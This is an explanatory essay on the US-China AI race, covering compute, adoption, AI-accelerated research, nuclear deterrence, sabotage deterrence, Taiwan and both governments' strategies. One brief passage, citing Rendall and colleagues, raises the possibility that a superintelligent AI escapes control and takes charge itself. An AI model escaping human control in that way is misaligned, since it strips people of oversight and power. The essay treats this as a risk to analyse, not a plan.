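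Nine times as many AI workers would not necessarily produce nine times as much. A company that already has enough AI systems to handle its accounts gains little from more of them, and in a factory the limit may be machinery. The ratio compares the most AI labour each country could field, but output also depends on how much of that labour employers can use.

### Use

Adoption is harder to measure than models or chips. Surveys of whether firms use AI count a firm where a few employees consult a chatbot the same as one that has automated most of its paperwork. Counts of installed robots have a similar weakness, since many factory robots repeat fixed movements and contain no AI.

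The available evidence suggests that China is stronger here than in frontier models, at least in manufacturing. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) presents an American think tank's survey as showing that China does very well at AI in the physical world, meaning robots and industrial equipment. This finding covers only one part of the economy and doesn't establish that Chinese firms use more AI overall. Zhou also reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that robotics was approaching its "ChatGPT moment". Wang has a commercial interest in this prediction, and he made it conditional on software breakthroughs that had not yet happened.

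Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. On that account, some of China's strength in applications is a response to its weakness in compute. A company that lacks the compute for the largest training runs has more reason to look for profitable uses of smaller models.

Anthropic writes that businesses abroad adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, and any such comparison is difficult because the seller of a closed model can count every request, while a firm that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers without telling anyone.

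Anthropic accepts that China could more than make up for having slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply around the world. The timescales make this plausible. If a firm needs a year to reorganise its work around AI, a country whose firms start six months earlier could be ahead in use even with models three months older.

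## Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

A lead of a few months in models would matter far more if it could grow into an advantage that no rival could undo. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has such an advantage when its superiority in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That standard is so high that the United States did not meet it from 1945 to 1949, when it had the world's only nuclear weapons but could not push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or keep it from building a bomb.

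Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). As Amadori and colleagues quote him, he thought that in a rapid explosion of AI progress "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems come to do most AI research, so whoever has the best ones improves them fastest.
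2. The leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it.
3. The leader quickly turns better AI into military or economic superiority over every rival.
4. No rival can stop the leader before that happens.

A lead in AI could become lasting dominance only if the leader can also control the AI it builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a superintelligent AI might escape control and end up in charge itself, in which case no country would have won.

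### AI that speeds up AI research

There is now direct evidence for the first premise. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and has models attempt them too. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

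The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

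Research also takes judgement, which is harder to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, with an automated researcher planned for March 2028. People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

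AI appears less capable in records of everyday work than in benchmark tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For September 2026, the projected length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times shorter, about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes. These lengths depend heavily on the success rate chosen. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Some tasks in such records may also be impossible, and if a quarter of them were, no model could reach 80%.

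METR has also assessed AI progress inside one laboratory, Anthropic, which let it examine training metrics, results from unreleased models and internal forecasts, and interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

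A doubling in the speed of AI progress does not necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if effort grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

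Suppose each improvement doubles research effort but makes the next improvement 1.5 times as hard. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), the third takes less than 7, and an infinite series of improvements would take four years in total. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits each increase in effort to 40%, the second improvement takes almost 13 months and the third almost 14, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

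Davidson thinks using AI to improve AI may or may not lead to runaway growth in practice. Anthropic's speed doubled without chips becoming the limit. He takes this to rule out the strictest bottleneck views, but chips could still become the limit later. Even without runaway growth, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that forecasts of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas usually get harder to find.

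### Whether the lead would grow

Faster progress does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in time. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and neither learns from the other. When the leader automates its research, its speed doubles. Three months later the follower reaches the same stage and its speed doubles too. The lag is still three months, but each month now contains twice as much progress, so the gap in ability has doubled. Roughly:

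gap in ability = speed of progress × lag in time

When scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rise by two points a month, a three-month lag amounts to a six-point gap. If scores rose by eight points a month, the same lag would amount to 24 points, almost five times the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 broke the record in November 2026.

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who think a lead will become dominance expect any gap to keep widening once AI does the research. By this formula, a constant lag produces a widening gap only while progress keeps accelerating. If improvements become harder to find and progress slows, the same lag produces a smaller and smaller gap. The lag itself grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more compute.

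Copying makes lasting dominance less likely. Followers can distil a leader's models or steal its weights, and even a public announcement can help them. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it included a chart showing that the model did better the more compute it used on an answer. Forethought observes that this announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic justified its cuts to METR's report as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that fits into a document, which a spy could steal more easily than the hardware in a data centre.

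A leader can protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Mowshowitz notes that one can explain the record of public models without any general acceleration in progress, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. However, a developer that withholds a model gives up sales that help pay for chips, and competing American firms have reason to release whatever they can sell.

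If copying keeps the lag from growing but doesn't close it, the leader still has a brief opportunity to gain a lasting advantage. A follower three months behind will have today's leading AI in three months, so the leader has to use its better AI before then to do something the follower can't undo by catching up.

### From better AI to military superiority

A short lead could matter first in cyberattack, because software can take effect within hours, while weapons take years to build. In March 2025 Mitre, an executive at the American research organisation RAND, gave senators testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model could look for flaws in enemy networks and repair those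 in its own side's.

The political scientist James Fearon considers how AI could affect war in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He concedes that if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's command networks, it might gain a large battlefield advantage for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, each would doubt that its own equipment would work in a war, which might make both less willing to attack.

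Cyberattack alone would not give anyone dominance over a nuclear power. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, hasn't forced it to stop building more of them. To overcome a secure second strike, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

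Aschenbrenner expected a lead in superintelligence to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined AI improving sensors and targeting, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Other analysts worry that AI could track the trucks that carry missiles on land and find missile submarines, which are hard to destroy because they are hard to locate.

Fearon replies that an attacker would have to find and destroy many submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment. If a country had 200 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two would survive. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance against each one. Nobody could rehearse such an attack in realistic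 conditions, so even a leader with excellent AI would have little reason to trust an estimate of the attack's chance of success.

The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, or hiding some of them in unexpected places. Fearon relays a suggestion that if sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

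The calculation would fail if one attack could disable everything at once, as a cyberattack on the system that relays launch orders might. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems more thoroughly from outside networks and encrypting the remaining radio links. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

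He considers missile defence even less promising for the attacker. Decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm the sensors, and a perfect shield would encourage enemies to deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggling instead. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

The main weakness in Fearon's reply is timing, because a government needs years to move submarines, build decoys and rewire command systems. But the leading country also needs time to build sensors and interceptors and train people to use them, so slow diffusion of technology counts against the third premise. Fearon also leaves out some imaginable powers, such as control over people's minds. He argues that policy would be pointless if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because no country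 could trust even its own government with it. His case is strongest against a disarming strike that a cautious leader would order, and weaker against a gradual loss of confidence in the deterrent, which he thinks could bring costly and dangerous arms racing.

### The economic route

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought asks whether the leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world until it produced more than 99% of global output.

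Under ordinary growth it could not. If one economy produces 60 units and another 40, and both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays 1.5 times the size of the other forever. Forethought argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work could break this pattern. Output could then buy more AI systems and robots, and these would produce more output, so growth would become faster as the economy became larger. Its simple model is:

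Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size and t is time in years. The economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current size. With k = 0.0005, an economy of 60 units starts out growing 3% a year, and one of 40 units 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
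| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the gap opens in the last few years, when the larger economy is growing by hundreds of percent a year. Shortly afterwards the formula reaches infinity, which no real economy can do, so it can only describe growth before physical limits take hold. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

A single country needs more than half of world output before it can pull away on its own, because otherwise the other countries could trade freely among themselves, form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An American share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of world output.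 The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Forethought imagines a sudden break cutting every country's output by two thirds, but thinks a fast-growing leader might accept the loss, or separate gradually enough that its output never fell.

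The harder problem is stopping others from copying. AI is most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. If German workers used American AI to learn to build advanced robots in German factories, many of the new machines would be in Germany. Competing American firms would want to sell such services, and to prevent this the government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer.

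Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. It describes two main ways this could happen. A bloc of allies could act together against authoritarian countries, or a small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. In the second case, power would first concentrate within one state, which would make it possible for that state to dominate others.

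Even then, economic size might not bring political control. Fearon argues that having an enormous economy doesn't give a country much ability to coerce another that has a secure nuclear force. If China's share of world output fell to 2%, it would lose most of its influence but could still deter an invasion.

### Whether a rival could stop the leader

A government that believed the first three premises would have a strong reason to interfere early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, tries to make this a source of stability through a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.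 Each state would know this in advance and so hold back.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible. It contends that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that each would have poor information about the other's progress, and that there is no obvious point at which an attack would be justified. In 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and separately David Abecassis, also argued that a rival's progress is hard to see and that there is no clear line that would trigger sabotage.

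These problems make one another worse. An early attack would hit what looks like ordinary commercial research, so the attacker would seem to have started a war without provocation. A late attack might come after the leader had copied its model to many sites or used it to strengthen its defences. Still, the proposal is more feasible than its critics' picture of hundreds of targets suggests, because sabotage only has to delay a rival's programme long enough to remove its lead, by six months, for example, if the leader is six months ahead.

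In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. That war had already begun, but a peacetime attack on a Chinese or American AI laboratory could start one.

Whether a leader would take that risk depends on beliefs more than on the technology itself. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's AI project ends in domination, *s* the chance that an attack prevents it, *V* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of the attack and any war that follows. Attacking seems worthwhile only if:

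*q* × *s* × *V* > *C*

If *q* is 10% and *s* is 30%, the attack makes sense only if the losses from it are less than 3% of the losses from domination. A war with a nuclear power would easily exceed that. With *s* still at 30%, a leader who puts *q* at 90% would accept losses of up to 27%. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether a race for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities makes such attacks more likely. The newsletter Import AI summed up the paper's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

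Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection as Fearon, describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI facilities well enough that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering its rival something, such as shared technology. Threatening retaliation is a weak deterrent against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

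In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States focus on resilience by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing for its enemies' new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead. In the inequality, protected facilities lower *s*, and the ability to survive a rival's breakthrough lowers *q*. Neither measure requires knowing exactly how far the other side has progressed.

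### Taiwan as a flashpoint

If fear of a shift in power led to war between the United States and China, Taiwan would be the most likely place for it. China claims the island, the United States arms it, and its factories make most of the world's leading-edge chips. A crisis there could therefore combine an old territorial dispute with a contest over the supply of computing power.

An American lead might make Beijing more impatient to take Taiwan. If Chinese leaders expected AI to make American forces much stronger within a few years, they could conclude that their best chance was now. They might also see taking the island as a way to slow the United States, since export controls limit Chinese developers' use of Taiwan's chip factories and American developers depend on them far more.

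China would benefit less than it seems. Suppose the United States has 72 units of AI compute and China has 10, and a war stops all new American supply while China adds five units in a year. The ratio falls from about 7 to 4.8. The American lead would narrow somewhat instead of growing, but existing American data centres would still be running. The United States could also expand production elsewhere, and China would lose what it still gets from Taiwan.

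A Chinese lead would create a different danger. Fearon suggests that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He believes the United States and its partners can protect their own missiles by moving and hiding them, though they would need time to adapt. In general he expects AI to favour defenders, because troops trying to take territory have to cross open ground or water under accurate fire.

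The danger of miscalculation would remain. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides could enter a war believing they would win. A secret cyberattack could add to the victim's overconfidence, because it would not know its forces were already compromised. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

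Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction. The side losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war until the other gives way, so how much each side cares may matter as much as its military strength. China could therefore keep a good deal of leverage over Taiwan even if the United States had much better AI. By the same reasoning, a war over the island would be especially dangerous, because each government might expect the other to back down first.

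### The weakest premises and the value of a smaller lead

The full argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If the premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. But they are connected, because the last three depend partly on how fast AI progresses. Very rapid progress would make copying harder, give the leader more capable weapons and leave rivals less time to react, while slower progress would weaken all three premises.

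The first premise is best supported in its modest form. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence that the process will keep accelerating is much weaker. The second premise is doubtful because followers have copied leaders well so far, and because acceleration alone widens the gap in ability without increasing how many months or years followers are behind.

The third premise is the most doubtful one when the rival has nuclear weapons. Neither better AI nor a larger economy makes it safe to invade a country that can destroy the invader's cities. The fourth premise is therefore less important than it looks, because China can avoid conquest without stopping American AI development, as long as its nuclear deterrent survives.

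A country leading in AI could gain a great deal even if it fell well short of world domination. Early users of a military technology have won territory with it before, as Fearon illustrates with Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better AI could give a country an advantage in spying, cyberattacks and weapons production, and help it win limited conflicts in which neither side would risk nuclear war.

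A lead can also help in negotiations. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return it would share in the technology's peaceful benefits and keep control of its own affairs. The offer would work only if Chinese leaders also believed that they had lost. A short or disputed lead might instead persuade them to try harder.

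The effects could be greatest for countries with neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons, which can neither match the leader nor deter it. Segal warns that if AI becomes able to improve itself quickly but still needs huge amounts of energy, compute and money, even middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up. Even if neither Washington nor Beijing gains a large enough lead to control the other, both could gain lasting power over the rest of the world.

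## The American and Chinese strategies and the theories of power behind them

Both governments want their country to lead in AI, but *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) describes them as making different bets. The United States invests most heavily in the strongest models and the hardware behind them, expecting superior capability to bring a lasting strategic advantage. China concentrates on getting cheaper, good-enough models into use across its economy and in foreign markets. This contrast is roughly right, but each government also does much of what people associate with the other.

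### The American strategy

In July 2025, the White House published its main strategy, America's AI Action Plan, which has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The innovation part, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with the statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Private companies would build those systems while the government removed obstacles for them. The White House told agencies to revise or repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state AI funding.

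On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, also lists a November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in scientific research, and a December 2025 order against state laws that obstruct a national AI policy.

Private companies supply most of the money. In April, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. On average, each of the four American companies would therefore spend about nine times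 as much in a year as Alibaba.

The administration's preference for light regulation came under pressure in 2026, when new models found software flaws that human experts had missed. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of a first draft of a security order. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a different version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

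Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this order and a military memorandum from the same week as a turn towards caution. The order gives security agencies a larger role, but a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. In September, Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president was again praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation.

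Washington also has an adoption policy, which is the main departure from the stereotype. The White House's Action Plan named "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck, especially in large, established organisations, and gave healthcare as an example. It proposed retraining for workers, national standards for particular industries, and centres where companies could test AI tools with regulators' support. It also asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing their use of AI with that of rival countries. The website's case for winning the race also depends on scale, since it predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards.

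The military has gone furthest. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, and Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly and from several suppliers. In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, explains that suppliers are a worry because the agencies run on computing infrastructure and models that private firms built and own, and that the agencies could not replace themselves. The memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or change an AI system the military depends on.

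### The Chinese strategy

*Intelligent everything*, an analysis by Australia's USSC, treats China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as a continuation of its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), China's State Council named six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

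The targets are loose enough that a household that buys a phone with an AI assistant might count as much as a factory that has reorganised its production line. The practical measures show more clearly how Beijing expects AI to spread. They include AI education at every level, shared sites for testing applications, government purchasing, more tolerance for failed trials, and course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, which CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* translates in full, would also select 1,000 companies as examples for others.

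China's government released the full text of its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 11 March 2026, according to Liao's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, with no guarantee of success. Chan finds that "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, is a priority of both the plan and a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. The state uses such "guidance funds" to steer private investors towards industries it favours. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang points to the plan's attention to legal rules for emerging industries and criticises the common view that China promotes technology through subsidies alone.

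Robotics suits China because its makers of electric cars, phones, batteries and sensors already produce many of the parts that robots need. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data. American companies lead in self-driving software and in general-purpose models for robots, but Chan thinks they may find it harder to manufacture in large numbers.

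The Chinese state plays its largest direct role in chips. In 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030 and created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which buys stakes in chip companies. The fund's third phase, in 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. That is less than the four American companies planned to spend in an average month of 2026, though much of their money goes into data centres rather than chip factories. Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese-made chips had 41%.

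Chinese developers also try to get more out of each chip. Many use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text, so a very large model needs far less computing power to run than its size suggests. They also use quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter but somewhat reduces quality. American developers use these methods too, but Chan considers them more central to Chinese research because Chinese firms have less hardware.

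Cheap models with open weights help spread Chinese AI at home and abroad. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads. But firms publish weights for business reasons and can stop doing so. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, private. A company that is behind can win users by giving its weights away, but a company near the frontier gives up more revenue by doing so. Chinese developers may therefore become less open if their models keep improving.

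### Whether Beijing is aiming at general AI

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a practical technology that makes many industries and public services more productive. He said their goal is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. His account fits the priority on robots and the AI+ plan, whose numerical targets all concern adoption.

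Chinese leaders also appear to care about more than applications. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it a month later. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which already describes a chatbot. The State Council's AI+ plan backed research on new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A government interested only in applications would have less need for either. Arcesati adds that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

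China's companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Such talk may be partly meant to attract investors and recruits, as it may be at AI companies in California. But if the state helps these companies get chips, electricity and researchers, it supports work on AGI whether or not it has adopted AGI as a goal.

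Official wording is weak evidence of either country's aims. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. Someone who counted the new term in later American documents could easily mistake the change in wording for the launch of a superintelligence programme.

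The evidence therefore supports Chan's claim well as a description of Beijing's published priorities, but less well as a prediction. He attributes China's approach partly to shortages of compute and capital, and says that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the rivalry were only about compute and a race to AGI. A government in that position has good reason to compete on something else, and may change its approach if it gets more chips. A crash AGI programme would be hard to hide completely, because it would need a large share of China's scarce compute. Signs of such a programme might include huge data centres without commercial customers, leading researchers who stop publishing, or an order to several companies to pool their chips.

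### Best model first, or widest use

The belief that power goes to whoever builds the best model first depends on the chain of premises behind the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. It also resembles leading-sector theory, an older idea in international relations. In that theory, a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. It earns monopoly profits from its inventions until others learn to copy them, and turns those profits into military strength.

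The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, argues against the leading-sector theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. In his view, these technologies raise a country's power mainly by making its whole economy more productive. Since other countries soon learn of an invention, how widely and how well each country uses it matters most.

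The technology spreads slowly because it is worth little until organizations change how they work to suit it. Electric motors are the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and gained little. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half twenty years later.

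Ding thinks some countries make such changes faster than others because they have better "skill infrastructure", the schools, training systems and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a technology, but to spread it a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a shipyard, and common standards so that a solution found in one place works in another. Good links between universities and companies help each learn what the other needs.

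### How the United States overtook Britain

Ding's main example is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Under the leading-sector theory, Germany would have had the advantage because its chemical companies dominated synthetic dyes, perhaps the most science-based industry of the time. Ding gives more weight to machine tools, the powered machines that cut, drill and grind metal to a consistent size.

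American gun makers had developed many of these machines earlier in the century to make weapons with interchangeable parts. Working metal involves much the same operations whatever the product, so mechanics could carry their methods from guns to sewing machines, and later to bicycles and cars. Britain knew about the machines. In the 1850s it sent officials to inspect American factories and bought American equipment for its rifle works at Enfield.

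According to Ding, the difference was how many people and industries in each country could use such machines. In 1862 Congress granted land to the states to fund colleges that taught engineering and agriculture. Technical institutes multiplied, and engineers' associations promoted standard sizes for screws and other parts, so that a bolt from one factory would fit a nut from another. British engineers still learned mostly through apprenticeships, which passed on the practices of one workshop. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that by 1913 output per person in the United States was about 8% above Britain's, while Germany's was about 26% below Britain's.

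The case shows that leadership in an advanced industry is not enough to overtake a rival. It doesn't prove that skills made the difference, because the United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials. Ding finds the same pattern in Britain's earlier rise and in Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but used computers less widely. Three cases are few to base a general law on. In all three, people had to learn the new skills, whereas AI might supply some of the skills itself.

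### Whether China is good at diffusion

If Ding is right, Beijing has chosen the better theory, but he doubts that China can carry it out. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he gives the example of cloud computing. China has strong providers such as Alibaba, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. He also finds that the Chinese military lags well behind the American one in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently with civilian industry, even though Beijing has made "military-civil fusion" a policy.

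Cloud use is a reasonable proxy for AI use in offices, since most companies reach AI models through the cloud. It is a poorer proxy for AI use in factories, because manufacturers can run small open-weight models on their own machines. China's record in robots and electric vehicles suggests that it can spread some technologies very fast when it already makes the hardware. The deficit may therefore exist in services and small firms but not in the industries that Beijing cares about most.

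The education and standards measures in the AI+ plan look like an attempt to build the skill infrastructure that Ding describes. They will take time, because a student who started university after the plan came out will graduate around 2029. The American system also has weaknesses, including the slow adoption that the White House itself has complained about. The United States may prove better at diffusion, as Ding expects, even though its strategy puts the frontier first.

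### Ding's dispute with Anthropic

Ding wrote the newsletter issue in reply to *2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper. The paper describes one future in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which China stays close and authoritarian governments shape the technology. It recommends tighter chip controls, in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. Ding, who has his own theory to defend, disputes the paper's assumption that everything important will happen within about two years.

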